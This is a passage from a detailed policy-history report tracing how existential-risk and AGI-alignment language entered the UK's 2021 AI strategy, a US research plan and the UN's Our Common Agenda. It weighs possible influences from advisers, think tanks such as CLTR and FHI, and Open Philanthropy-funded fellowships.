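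The Act also does not show that wording from outside government stays out of binding texts. A definition of existential risk remained in it through two rounds of revision, and the June version might have come from an adviser who was never publicly named. If a memo to Portman's or Peters's staff were found that predated 23 June 2022 and contained the bill's definitions, the Act would be one of the clearest cases of copying.

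## A sentence without a public drafting record: the UK National AI Strategy of 2021

Nobody has identified an outside author for the definitions in the American Act, but its three published versions show when each definition changed. The British government published only the final text of its National AI Strategy. Explaining how a sentence on artificial general intelligence got into it therefore requires comparing the strategy with what others had written by September 2021 and closely examining its wording and notes.

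### The sentence and the promises around it

The sentence opens the last section of the governance chapter, near the end of the document. In it, the UK Government said it took seriously both the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI and "the unforeseeable changes that it would mean for the UK and the world". The government did not explain how a system might become non-aligned or what such a system might do. The next sentence is about deepfakes, misinformation and attacks on infrastructure, which the government had to consider "here and now".

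Three promises follow:

- The Office for AI would coordinate work across government "to accurately assess long term AI safety and risks". This would include evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure.
- The government would find "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI".
- Central government would work with the national security agencies to consider both narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, and more general AI as "a top-level security issue".

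The list of actions at the end of the chapter also includes working with defence officials and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". A summary near the front describes this work more positively, as finding out how the public sector can "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". In the summary, the government also promises "horizon scanning", a regular search for signs of future developments, to make itself more aware of AI safety. The time allowed for this is six months in the PDF and up to twelve in the web version that the UK Government published on 22 September. The AGI sentence is the same in both. None of these promises came with a budget.

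A longer passage on page 17 gives the reasoning. The strategy began with grounds for doubt, noting that since the 1950s hype about AI had repeatedly given way to "AI winters" and the promised results had always stayed "about 20 years away". It acknowledged that AGI might seem like science fiction, but said that concern about "non-human-aligned systems" was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The government would focus first on the effects of existing systems. It also took the "firm stance" that it should watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer AI in "a peaceful, human-aligned direction".

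The White House concluded in 2016 that the long-term worry about AI should have little effect on policy. The UK National AI Strategy started from much the same premises but concluded that the worry deserved some immediate work by officials.

The Office for AI belonged jointly to the business department and the digital and culture department, whose secretaries of state, Kwasi Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries, signed the strategy's forewords. Kwarteng wrote about growth and turning Britain into a "science and innovation superpower", and Dorries promised "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". Neither mentioned AGI or catastrophe, and the executive summary doesn't mention AGI either. Nothing in the forewords suggests that the ministers had asked for the sentence, and Dorries, who had been in the job for a week, can hardly have shaped the text.

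### What people had written by February 2021

The oldest text worth comparing is *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, a set of notes from 2019. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, AI that could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power. The writer belonged to the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members prioritise existential risk. The writer applied good practice from Britain's civil nuclear industry to AI, recommending that governments recognise the danger, make somebody responsible for it, pay for research, record failures, regulate, add layers of defence and help AI companies protect themselves from hackers.

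Recognition came first in that scheme, but the writer left recognising the extreme risks of AI for "further down the line". Experts disagreed about the danger, and the writer doubted that a government could sensibly acknowledge it yet. The House of Lords committee on AI had stopped short of doing so in 2018. The writer therefore advised worried academics to build a consensus, or to demonstrate that one existed. The strategy's remark about "the fringes of the field" claims less than a consensus, only that respectable people share the concern, and the government evidently thought this was enough.

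The writer posted the notes only in 2022, so officials could not have found them in public before the strategy came out. The writer intended them for use "if opportunities arise to engage sympathetic policy makers", so a private copy may have reached somebody. But the ideas they share with the strategy, on long-range risk assessment and technical expertise in government, are common. The notes are more useful as a record of what one advocate of government action thought realistic two years before the strategy. The government went further in recognising the risk than the writer had thought realistic.

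In January 2021, the UK AI Council published its *AI Roadmap*, whose central request was for a national strategy. Its 16 recommendations cover research, skills, data, public trust and the adoption of AI, and the text contains nothing about AGI, alignment or existential risk. The Council did want the country to plan "for the next 10-50 years", but in connection with ethics, security and social impact. It proposed an ambitious research programme on safe and explainable AI because this would speed up the use of AI across many sectors. In 2016, the engineers in Pittsburgh had given the same reason for working on safety. The Council also warned that people who did not understand AI were vulnerable to "over-persuasive hype or misplaced fear".

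The absence is striking given who took part. The outside contributors included Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who has written at length about the control of advanced AI, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, a company founded to build AGI. But the Council's members included Nick Jennings, who had assured MPs in 2016 that AGI would not trouble anyone in the room within their lifetime. With more than a hundred outside experts contributing, the drafters may have kept to what nearly everyone could support.

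One phrase in the strategy's long-term passage resembles the Roadmap, where the Council also described a history of "excessive hype followed by 'AI winters'". The Council then argued that this time was different because hundreds of millions of people were already using the technology, while the strategy moves from the same history to AGI. The phrase is standard in accounts of the field, but officials in the Office for AI served as the Council's secretariat, so they certainly knew the Roadmap.

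The UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) followed on 22 February, when ministers were still "considering" whether to have a national strategy. The response does not discuss AGI, and it uses "non-aligned" only in the name of the Non-Aligned Movement of states, in a table of definitions of autonomous weapons. It credits FHI for a survey of where AI researchers would like to work, in which 35 per cent chose the UK. The strategy uses the same survey but credits FHI's partner, an institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Officials were therefore reading at least some of FHI's research in the months before the strategy, and they used it to discuss visas and talent.

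Neither text proves that officials had no view on AGI in early 2021. The Lords had asked about public understanding, jobs, regulators and weapons, and a department answering those questions had no reason to bring up superintelligence. But the strategy did not yet exist, so the sentence was probably added to it in the seven months after the February response.

### "Future Proof" and the strategy compared

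One group tried to influence the strategy while officials were preparing it. In June, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) urged the government in *Future Proof* to build extreme risks into its "upcoming AI strategy". Toby Ord's co-authors, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, ran CLTR and had both worked in Whitehall, he in the office of the international development secretary and she as a consultant in the Cabinet Office. Contributors to the AI chapter came from CSER, FHI and OpenAI. The report invited officials to meet the experts or arrange a workshop, and it gave a cost for most of its proposals.

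It rated the government's attention to AI risk "amber", meaning some but not much. The chapter on AI has five recommendations, and a later chapter on research has two more about AI.

| Recommendation in *Future Proof* | Closest text in the strategy | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Build the government's capacity to anticipate and monitor AI progress (£600,000 a year) | More precise and timely monitoring of progress, and horizon scanning | Shared substance and similar wording |
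| Bring technical experts into government through a placement scheme (£1.5 million a year) | Evaluate technical expertise in government | Shared subject, weaker action |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command and control, and persuade other countries to do the same | None | Absent |
| Stress-test AI systems throughout their lifetimes (£200,000 a year) | Support for an industry that checks whether AI systems are trustworthy | Related aim, different method |
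| Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | None, though the ministry would publish its approach to using AI | Absent |
| Provide free computing power for socially beneficial uses and for research on AI safety, security and alignment (£35 million a year) | A review of national computing needs, and an assessment of the value of research infrastructure | Partly shared substance |
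| Spend more on AI safety research, including alignment | A new research programme whose "emphasis on AI theory" would support safety | Partly shared substance, no dedicated money |

Monitoring is the only recommendation that the government adopted more or less in full, but without the funding. The omission of the two recommendations on nuclear weapons and military definitions is weak evidence about whether officials listened, because those subjects belong to a different department, which was writing its own AI strategy.

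The recommendation on autonomous weapons was also partly out of date. Ord and colleagues criticised a definition in an older military publication, under which a machine would need almost human-level intelligence to count as autonomous. In February the UK government had told the Lords that it had since accepted NATO's definitions, and that the ministry had no working definition of lethal autonomous weapons. If the strategy had presented the old definition as current, the copied mistake would have helped identify its source, but the strategy doesn't discuss the definition.

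The most suggestive match is in the promise about the Office for AI, whose assessment of long-term risks was to include evaluating technical expertise and research infrastructure. Evaluating expertise is an obvious step, but research infrastructure is an odd item to find in a paragraph about risk, and the drafters gave no reason for including it. In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues argued that universities and charities could not afford the computing power that modern AI research needs, and that research had consequently leaned towards short-term aims and away from safety and alignment. Somebody with that argument in mind might well include research infrastructure in an assessment of long-term risk.

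But "research infrastructure" is also a stock phrase in British science funding, and it can mean laboratories or data as easily as computers. The strategy's separate review of computing needs was about innovation, commercialisation and deployment, and did not mention safety. Ord and colleagues pointed out that an American commission on AI and national security had also recently proposed subsidised computing for researchers. The match makes CLTR's influence more plausible but does not rule out the other sources.

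### Differences in wording

If somebody had based the strategy's AGI sentence on *Future Proof*, some of the original wording would probably have survived. *Future Proof* describes "a human-level AI that is not aligned with human objectives and values", and its chapters on AI do not use the term AGI. The strategy has "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" in one place and "non-human-aligned systems" in another. An official working from *Future Proof* would have had to turn fairly plain English into specialist vocabulary, but officials editing outside advice usually do the reverse.

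The two texts also treat forecasts differently. Ord and colleagues called it striking that hundreds of scientists, when surveyed, gave a median date of 2040 for AI reaching general human-level intelligence. In 2021 that was about 20 years away, the same interval that the strategy's drafters had presented as a long-running embarrassment for the field. The drafters may not have had this survey in mind, but they evidently didn't think a date would help their case. They gave no estimate of when AGI might arrive and relied on the reputation of the people who were worried.

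A third difference is that the strategy, like the White House report, omits the explanation of the danger that Ord and colleagues gave under the heading of alignment: a very capable system pursuing an incorrectly specified goal might take harmful actions. The strategy's only hint at a mechanism is its statement that AI could transform society "long before any system 'wakes up'". This is misleading, and Nate Soares of MIRI had told the White House that waking up was not the problem. The drafters may have meant the phrase as a joke, but an alignment specialist would probably have removed it.

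"Extreme risks" is the central term of *Future Proof*, and the strategy also mentions "the extreme risks that could be made real with AGI". The shared term is not good evidence of a link between the two texts, because a House of Lords committee was holding an inquiry into extreme risks in 2021, and anyone in Whitehall who worked on resilience would have met the expression.

### The three endnotes

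The UK Government cited no source for the sentence near the end of the strategy, but it listed three in the endnotes for the passage on page 17.

The first source, cited for the words about non-human-aligned systems, is a 2016 *MIT Technology Review* article, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". Russell wrote it with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later led FHI's research on AI governance. The second is *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book on how to keep advanced machines under human control. The third, cited for the aim of a human-aligned direction, is a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

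*Future Proof* is not among the sources in the strategy's 54 notes. The omission doesn't prove much, but the drafters did cite other outside organisations, including Microsoft, Tech Nation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI. Ord and colleagues had also cited the GCHQ paper, though an official writing about AI and security that year would have known about it anyway.

Russell is the better-documented influence. He co-wrote the 2014 article with Stephen Hawking that MPs quoted in their report on robotics, so the strategy was the second British official text to support a warning about advanced AI with his published work. Both articles had co-authors with ties to existential-risk groups, Max Tegmark of FLI on the first and Dafoe on the second. As in Washington and in the Commons, the network seems to have reached the drafters mainly through published work. However, an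 official who already held the opinion may have added the citation afterwards to support it with respectable names.

### Weighing the explanations

When the strategy came out, some people in the effective altruism community inferred from the quality of its section on AGI that the government must have received good advice. Others in the community later credited *Future Proof* with influencing government policy at the highest levels, and gave the section as an example. Their evidence was the section itself, which had appeared three months after the report and dealt with one of its subjects. Both arguments infer a cause from the text, but several causes would have produced the same text.

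CLTR's advocacy is one possible source of the sentence. CLTR wrote early enough to influence the strategy, targeted it directly and knew how government worked. Its priorities also overlap with the strategy's promises on monitoring, expertise and infrastructure. Conversations with officials could have begun before June, which would make the publication date matter less. But the distinctive wording doesn't match, and the government funded none of the proposals in the strategy.

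The evidence of access is strongest for the AI Council. The UK Government wrote that the Council had played "a central role in gathering evidence" and had led discussions with the wider AI community after January. Somebody may have raised AGI in those discussions. But the Council as a body had an obvious opportunity in the Roadmap to ask for a national strategy to cover AGI, and it didn't.

A third possibility is that one or more officials, or advisers in Downing Street, already took AGI seriously and used the strategy to put that view on record. This fits the choice of sources, the specialist terms and the slightly defiant tone of the "firm stance". It also explains why the subject appears in the body of the document but not in the ministers' forewords. However, this explanation is hard to disprove, since almost any sentence in a government document could reflect the personal views of an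 unnamed official.

These explanations are compatible, and a combination is more likely than any one alone. Outside advocates seldom get a sentence into a strategy unless someone on the drafting side wants it there, and that official has an easier time if a respectable report has just argued for it. The evidence is circumstantial, but it best fits an insider supplying most of the words about AGI and CLTR strengthening the practical promises that follow them. If so, *Future Proof* probably changed the government's commitments more than its description of the danger.

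A dated draft could settle much of this. If the sentence was already in the draft in May 2021, the published report cannot have supplied it, although its authors might have suggested it in person. If the promise about research infrastructure first appeared in July, CLTR's case would be much stronger. Anyone can request such drafts under British freedom of information law, but departments can withhold material on how they formed a policy if they judge that withholding it serves the public interest.

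### How much the sentence committed the government to

By the time the 2019 notes appeared, their writer no longer thought that governments needed to recognise existential risk from AI explicitly. In a comment added in 2022, the writer said it mattered more that rules for today's systems should still work if the extreme risks became real. Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI had given MPs similar advice in 2016. If this view is right, a government could do most of what the groups wanted without mentioning AGI, so mentions of it may be a poor guide to what governments had done.

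Acknowledging the risk was still arguably useful. The notes had put recognition first because a minister cannot be responsible for a risk that the government has not acknowledged. Junior officials can also cite a published sentence to justify working on a subject that colleagues might otherwise find eccentric. The strategy went slightly beyond recognition by giving the Office for AI a coordinating job, but it did not follow the notes' recommendation to name a minister who would answer for the risk.

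In the strategy, the government promised a white paper, a formal statement of policy, on AI regulation by early 2022. It instead published a preliminary policy paper that July, and the white paper followed in March 2023. In the July paper, the government asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks. AGI was the most hypothetical risk that the government had said it took seriously, and ten months after the strategy it was not asking the bodies with legal powers over AI to prepare for AGI. An official could reconcile this with the strategy, in which the government had given responsibility for long-term risk to the Office for AI and not to the regulators.

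## Advisers, secondees and fellows: what career records show

If an official who already took AGI seriously put the sentence into the British strategy, records of appointments are an obvious place to look for that person. People who have advised governments usually mention it in their biographies, so ties between existential-risk groups and official posts are easy to find. But a biography seldom names the documents its subject worked on, and many give no dates.

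Discussions of how these ideas reached governments return most often to four people.

| Person | Tie to an existential-risk group | Official role | Official text the person is known to have worked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominic Cummings | None known, but he had written about AI risk | Chief adviser to the British Prime Minister, July 2019 to November 2020 | None with existential-risk language |
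| Markus Anderljung | Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI | Secondment to the Cabinet Office, undated | None known |
| Toby Ord | FHI researcher | Adviser to British, American and UN bodies, mostly undated | The UN Secretary-General's *Our Common Agenda*, as one of many outside experts |
| Jason Matheny | Earlier work at FHI | Head of a US intelligence research agency from 2015, member of a national AI commission, White House official from 2021 to 2022 | The US research plan for AI of 2016, as co-chair of the task force |

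### Three advisers in Whitehall

Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum, could not have drafted the British sentence as an adviser. He left Downing Street in November 2020, and three months later ministers were still telling the House of Lords that they were considering whether to have an AI strategy. He may have encouraged an official who later worked on the strategy. In March 2019 he had published a blog post that discussed the safety of AGI alongside that of nuclear weapons, and in July of that year Boris Johnson, the new Prime Minister, made him his chief adviser. Few people had more power to put an eccentric subject on a department's agenda.

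Anderljung's biography at the Centre for the Governance of AI mentions a past secondment to the Cabinet Office as a senior policy specialist, but it does not give dates or name a document. CLTR's *Future Proof* (Ord and colleagues) also lists him among its eleven authors. If he was inside government while officials were drafting the strategy, he would have had access to the people responding to an outside proposal he had helped to write.

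Even then, he would have been working outside the Office for AI, which belonged to other departments. Cabinet Office staff may well have commented on a draft, but a specialist there could equally have spent the whole secondment on other work. The dates of his secondment and the name of his team would resolve most of this uncertainty.

Ord's contacts with the British government were wider and looser. Edge's *Toby Ord*, a short biography, lists the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science among the bodies he has advised. The Future of Humanity Institute reported in an undated notice that Ord had met a special adviser, a political appointee who works for ministers, at 10 Downing Street. According to the notice, they discussed the risks of future technologies and the institutions needed to manage research on them. The notice doesn't name the Prime Minister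 of the day or any document that the conversation might have affected.

Johnson once quoted Ord by name, in a speech on climate change to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2021, the day the AI strategy appeared. He compared humanity to a reckless 16-year-old and borrowed Ord's remark that we are just old enough to get into serious trouble. The speech shows that somebody in Downing Street had read Ord, or had read about him, but it has no bearing on AGI.

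Ord, who is on the Edge list, may matter more for the United States. He had advised the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range forecasts for the American government. In a 2021 report on global trends, the council named "runaway AI" as an existential risk, along with engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, the Senate committee behind the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act cited the council on existential risk. If Ord's advice concerned that forecast, his vocabulary could have reached an American law through a government publication, without anyone from an existential-risk group speaking to a senator's staff. This is only a lead for now, because the biography doesn't give the date or subject of his advice.

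### Jason Matheny and the American research plan

A search of official biographies for existential-risk groups would miss Matheny, because U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) and CSET's *Jason Matheny* both record that he worked at Oxford University but don't mention FHI. Yet he had written about extinction himself, and *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites his estimate that some ten thousand trillion people could still come to exist even if humanity never left Earth. Such estimates are the basis of the argument that preventing extinction should take priority over almost everything else.

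Jason Matheny's government career began in intelligence research. He ran the office for "Anticipating Surprise" at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the US intelligence agencies. He became IARPA's director on 3 August 2015, according to the office that oversees those agencies (ODNI, 2015).

The following summer Matheny got much closer to the drafting of an AI policy text than anyone else discussed here. On 15 June 2016 the White House subcommittee on AI ordered a federal research plan to accompany its main report. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) names Matheny and Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation as the co-chairs of the task force that developed it.

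The plan's chapter on safety includes a passage on long-term safety and value alignment. It states that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement". It calls for research on how to check that a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals, how to confine it during evaluation, how it could infer what its users value, and how to give it values that would survive its changes to itself.

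This is much closer to the groups' research programme than the main report's page on general AI. The plan includes value learning, which Bostrom had recommended and the main report omitted. It also describes how a machine might drift from its designers' intentions, the part of the argument that officials in Washington, Brussels and London otherwise tended to leave out.

Matheny may have supplied the passage. He shared control of the text and, of the two co-chairs, is the one with a known background in existential risk. He was also in touch with people who cared about the subject while the task force was working. EA Global's *Government Driven Science & Technology* (2016) lists a 20-minute talk by him at an effective altruism conference in Berkeley on 7 August.

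But the task force had eleven other members, and the National Science and Technology Council thanked another 17 people for helping to write, edit and review the document. The drafters drew on material from federal agencies, public meetings, published research and replies to the RFI, including Bostrom's and FLI's. An official who had never met Matheny could have compiled the passage from these sources.

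The two explanations together account for more than either does alone. The drafters had a list of research topics from the replies, and at least one person in charge already understood why somebody might want them. A different group of officials handled the main report, and they used much less of the same replies. This contrast is circumstantial evidence that the task force's membership mattered, though a research plan also has more room for speculative topics than a policy statement does.

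Matheny's later posts are better documented than their effects. He became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to CSET, he received three White House titles at once in 2021, covering technology and national security in the President's office, the National Security Council and OSTP. He left in July 2022 to run RAND, a large policy research organisation. His biographies do not mention any text that he worked on at the White House.

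Career records do show one connection between Matheny and the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. While he was at CSET, he wrote an article with Senators Rob Portman and Dick Durbin arguing that Congress must be able to function in a crisis that prevents members from meeting in person. Portman, who later became one of the Act's two sponsors, had therefore already worked with someone who knew the literature on extinction. But the article was about how Congress should operate, and Matheny was working for the White House when Portman introduced the bill in June 2022. The connection makes Matheny a good person to ask about the bill's definitions, but it is no reason to think he wrote them.

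### The wording of "Our Common Agenda"

Ord's work for the United Nations can be compared with a published text, *Our Common Agenda* (2021). In 2020 member states marked the UN's 75th anniversary by asking the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for recommendations on current and future challenges, which he presented in that report in September 2021. Supporters of the existential-risk groups were delighted to find the groups' vocabulary in it, and critics later cited it as proof of the groups' influence.

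The term "existential risk" first appears in a passage about the internet, where Guterres applied it to the ability to spread disinformation on a large scale and undermine established facts. The researchers use it for threats that could destroy humanity or its prospects. Few of them would expect disinformation to do that by itself, though it might make a society worse at handling a catastrophe.

The later uses are closer to theirs. Guterres warned that the world should prepare for threats "more extreme, or even existential" than COVID-19. In a section on major risks, he wrote that in the nuclear age "humanity acquired the power to bring about its own extinction", and that technology, climate change and diseases from animals now made "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" likely. He called for better definitions of such risks, but argued that governments should not wait for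 agreement on them before acting.

Guterres did not name AI when he listed what the next extreme event might be. He mentioned a pandemic, a war, a biological attack, a cyberattack, a nuclear event and an environmental disaster, and ended with "technological or scientific developments gone awry". That phrase could include an AI system beyond human control, but it could just as well mean a laboratory accident.

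He discussed AI elsewhere, in a proposal for a Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology. He suggested that the compact could help connect people to the internet, protect their data and deal with discrimination and misleading content, and then that it could promote "regulation of artificial intelligence to ensure that this is aligned with shared global values". The suggestion is about regulation, although its wording resembles descriptions of the alignment problem, and "this" could mean either the technology or the rules. A government could follow the suggestion by banning biased hiring software, without considering whether a very capable machine might pursue the wrong goal.

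The word "long-termism" appears once, where Guterres proposes a Futures Lab, a network of forecasters and planners who would help governments improve their "long-termism, forward action and adaptability". In philosophy, longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, partly because so many people may live in it. Guterres was concerned with a shorter period. He wrote about the 10.9 billion people expected to be born this century, and proposed an envoy to represent those born over the next hundred years. Lynch (2022), in *DevExplains*, quotes a UN official's estimate that the Futures Lab would look five to ten years ahead.

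### What Ord contributed

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord* lists the UN among the organisations he has advised, and in this case some of the advice is known. When the UN consulted him as an outside expert, he stressed that "future generations" does not just mean young people, and that international institutions should start to address risks worse than COVID-19, including existential ones.

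Both points are in the finished text. Guterres divided his chapter on the future into one part on younger generations and another on future generations, and he used the pandemic as a warning of worse to come. The passage on nuclear weapons also resembles Ord's account of history. In an interview with Andy Fitch about *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord described the atomic bomb as the point when human-made dangers overtook natural ones.

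None of these ideas was his alone. Scientists and philosophers had been warning since the 1950s that nuclear weapons could end humanity. The UN agency UNESCO adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997. Guterres noted that his predecessor had suggested in 2013 that they have an envoy. Ord told Fitch that legislatures might reserve seats for representatives of future generations, but Wales already had a commissioner with a similar job.

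The UN also published a partial list of its sources, *Acknowledgments and selected references*, which separates written contributions to the process from other works that the drafters used. The contributions include a paper by T. Hale, evidently Thomas Hale, an Oxford professor who later wrote with Ord on the same subject, and a report on future generations by the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN. None is by Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is listed among the other works. He may have given his advice in conversation, since the UN says that contributions came in many forms and that the list is incomplete. Still, the list is good evidence that the drafters knew his book. There is no equally good evidence that the British strategy's drafters knew *Future Proof*.

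Several other people had at least as much access. The Secretary-General's office led the work, according to the United Nations' *A Moment for Reinvigorating Multilateralism*. Lynch writes that Volker Türk, then an adviser to Guterres and later the UN's human rights chief, led the drafting team. The follow-up also stayed with a career official. The director of the later Common Agenda team had more than 25 years at the UN, according to Perry World House's *Michèle Griffin*. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, reports in *Our Common Agenda* that it did research for the Secretary-General's office, reviewed recommendations and ran an online consultation. The consultation produced more than 520 proposals from participants in 147 countries.

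People close to the drafting disagreed about what had inspired the text. One UN insider told Lynch that some contributors had drawn on *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about an international agency that defends people not yet born. Another official denied that the book had influenced the main authors and attributed the similarities to coincidence. Since even insiders disagreed about the novel's influence, outsiders should be cautious about tracing a paragraph to a philosopher.

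The text also uses "existential risk" loosely, to describe disinformation. Ord's definition would exclude disinformation, and he would presumably have objected if he had reviewed that paragraph, so he seems to have influenced the passages on major risks and future generations without controlling the vocabulary generally. His advice probably made those passages more ambitious. It did not get the groups' concern about AI into the text, and there is no sign in the published accounts that he tried.

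His other UN writing is easier to trace because he signed it. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* reproduces his contribution to a 2022 UN Development Programme report, in which he discussed the institutions needed to manage existential risk. In January 2023, *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023), which Ord wrote with three co-authors, followed up the Secretary-General's proposal for such a declaration. Signed contributions, however, commit the UN to very little.

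### Paid placements and when they began

Advisers such as Ord and Matheny were invited or appointed one at a time, but a donor can pay for a whole group of people to work in or near government. The main donor here was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded largely by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By December 2021 it had given about $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, though some of that work had nothing to do with existential risk. By then it had given more than $14 million to FHI.

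Open Philanthropy's largest early investment in Washington was a $55 million grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019. CSET studies technology and national security, including computer chips, skilled migration and China's AI industry. It is not an existential-risk group, and most of its advice to Congress doesn't depend on the idea of superintelligence. The grant shows that Open Philanthropy wanted better-informed AI policy, but not that CSET's staff shared its view of extinction.

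In 2021, Open Philanthropy announced a more direct scheme, the Technology Policy Fellowship. It offered to pay people to work on AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to a year, renewable. The first placements came in 2022, too late for fellows to have influenced the White House reports, California's resolution, the European guidelines, the British strategy or *Our Common Agenda*.

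Two American texts, NIST's risk framework and the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, were still in progress. A fellow in the right office could have suggested a definition of existential risk to the senators' staff or a sentence on catastrophic risk to NIST, but nobody has publicly identified one who did. To investigate this, a researcher would need the 2022 fellows' names, host offices and start dates, to see whether any arrived before the bill's introduction in June or NIST's second draft in August.

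The placements that made the news came later, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit that took over this kind of fellowship with Open Philanthropy's support. In a long investigation published in October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows, and that current and former fellows were working in the departments of defence, homeland security and state and on congressional committees that dealt with AI. In December 2023 it reported that staff at RAND, by then led by Matheny, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

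These reports concern people and texts of 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a leading political subject, so they don't explain how existential-risk language first entered government, though they are sometimes cited as if they did. The report on RAND makes a claim about drafting that is much stronger than anything known about fellows before 2023, but it isn't evidence of what happened in that earlier period.

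### The charge of undue influence

The most developed criticism of the network came from inside it. Carla Zoe Cremer was at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER when they first set out their argument in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). They objected to the beliefs on which they thought the field had been built, and to how few people held them, but did not deny that extinction deserved study.

Cremer and Kemp named three views. Transhumanists hope that technology will turn people into something better. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, so they count creating more happy lives as an improvement. Strong longtermists hold that effects on the far future can outweigh effects on people alive today. In the 2024 version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp argue that each view is uncommon and that the combination is rarer. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter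 of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and another in which 90 per cent of the members of a transhumanist association were men.

They argue that this matters for policy because the definition includes these beliefs. If an existential risk is anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, somebody has to decide what that potential is. Under Bostrom's early definitions, a peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would count as a catastrophe. An official who adopts the term may therefore adopt a view of the future that most voters would reject.

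Cremer and Kemp also describe a concentration of power. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and wealthy donors, some of whom also hold advisory positions, supply much of the money. As evidence that the ideas had reached governments, they cite the UN Secretary-General's report, Johnson's reference to Ord and CLTR's work with British officials. They add that *Future Proof* followed Ord's book in recommending research on aligned AI rather than slowing the technology down or putting it under democratic control. On recruitment, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday* that career advice, online forums, forecasting and prize competitions sustain a community whose members reinforce one another's beliefs.

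Defenders reply that the placements are not unusual. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and a 1970 law lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Governments short of technical knowledge have to get it from somewhere, and companies are the most likely alternative. This is a good defence of fellowships in general. It is less convincing for a programme that depends on one donor, because a scientific society that recruits from every discipline is unlikely to favour a single theory of which risks matter most.

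They also object that fellows and researchers disagree with one another. Donors did not get a uniform message from these people. Cremer and Kemp, two of the field's sharpest critics, are the best example, since they worked at FHI and CSER. CSER's staff opened their evidence to the Lords with an argument about fairness, and said nothing about AGI when the European expert group asked for comments on it.

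The texts only partly support the critics. California's legislators endorsed FLI's principles without changing them, and the American research plan has a passage that reads much like the work of FHI or MIRI. But the UN adopted the term "existential risk" without the philosophy that worries Cremer and Kemp. Guterres used it for extinction, nuclear war and online lies, and never for a failure to reach technological maturity. Officials seem to have applied a striking term to what already concerned them. The same officials soon wanted to distance themselves from effective altruism, as Lynch found after the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its richest supporters, was charged with fraud.

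Most of the careers described here show only a tie to a group, which doesn't prove that the person wrote any government text. These records therefore don't support the claim that the network wrote government policy before 2023. They don't fully answer Cremer and Kemp, whose complaint is partly about who has access to officials. A donor can affect which experts officials hear from, and which risks those experts have been paid to study, without changing a document's wording in any traceable way. Governments could make the dispute easier to settle by publishing, for each adviser and secondee, who paid them, when they served and which documents they worked on. The public can learn little of this at present. Matheny's official biographies, for example, give "Oxford University" where they should name FHI.

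## Influence the groups claimed for themselves

British universities have to report in writing how their research has affected the world outside academia, and some of their funding depends on how convincing those reports are. FHI and CSER both belonged to universities, so officials received formal accounts of what the two groups had changed, each with a list of evidence.

The exercise is the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which panels of experts score university research subject by subject. Universities submit case studies of their "impact". *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies* (Stevenson, Grant and colleagues, 2023) defines impact, in the official terms, as an effect on, change or benefit to the economy, public policy and other areas of life "beyond academia". Universities submitted more than 6,000 case studies for the 2021 round, in which impact counted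 for a quarter of the score. The funding bodies use the scores to divide about £2 billion a year.

A case study runs to about five pages. The standard form, which the University of Cambridge used for CSER, gives universities roughly 750 words to describe the effects and lets them list about ten supporting sources. It has no section on who else might have caused those effects. Universities also choose which case studies to submit (Oxford's philosophers submitted eight in 2021), so evidence that a committee ignored is unlikely to appear. These conditions favour generous claims, but universities have to name their sources, so anyone can check how good the support is.

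### Oxford's claims about Parliament

The University of Oxford built its 2021 study of FHI around Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had sold more than 250,000 copies. It linked FHI's evidence to recommendations from three groups of parliamentarians:

- The Commons Science and Technology Committee proposed a standing commission on AI after Owen Cotton-Barratt testified.
- The Lords Committee on AI asked for more funded PhD places in AI and machine learning. It also wanted applicants for research money to show that they understood how people might misuse their work.
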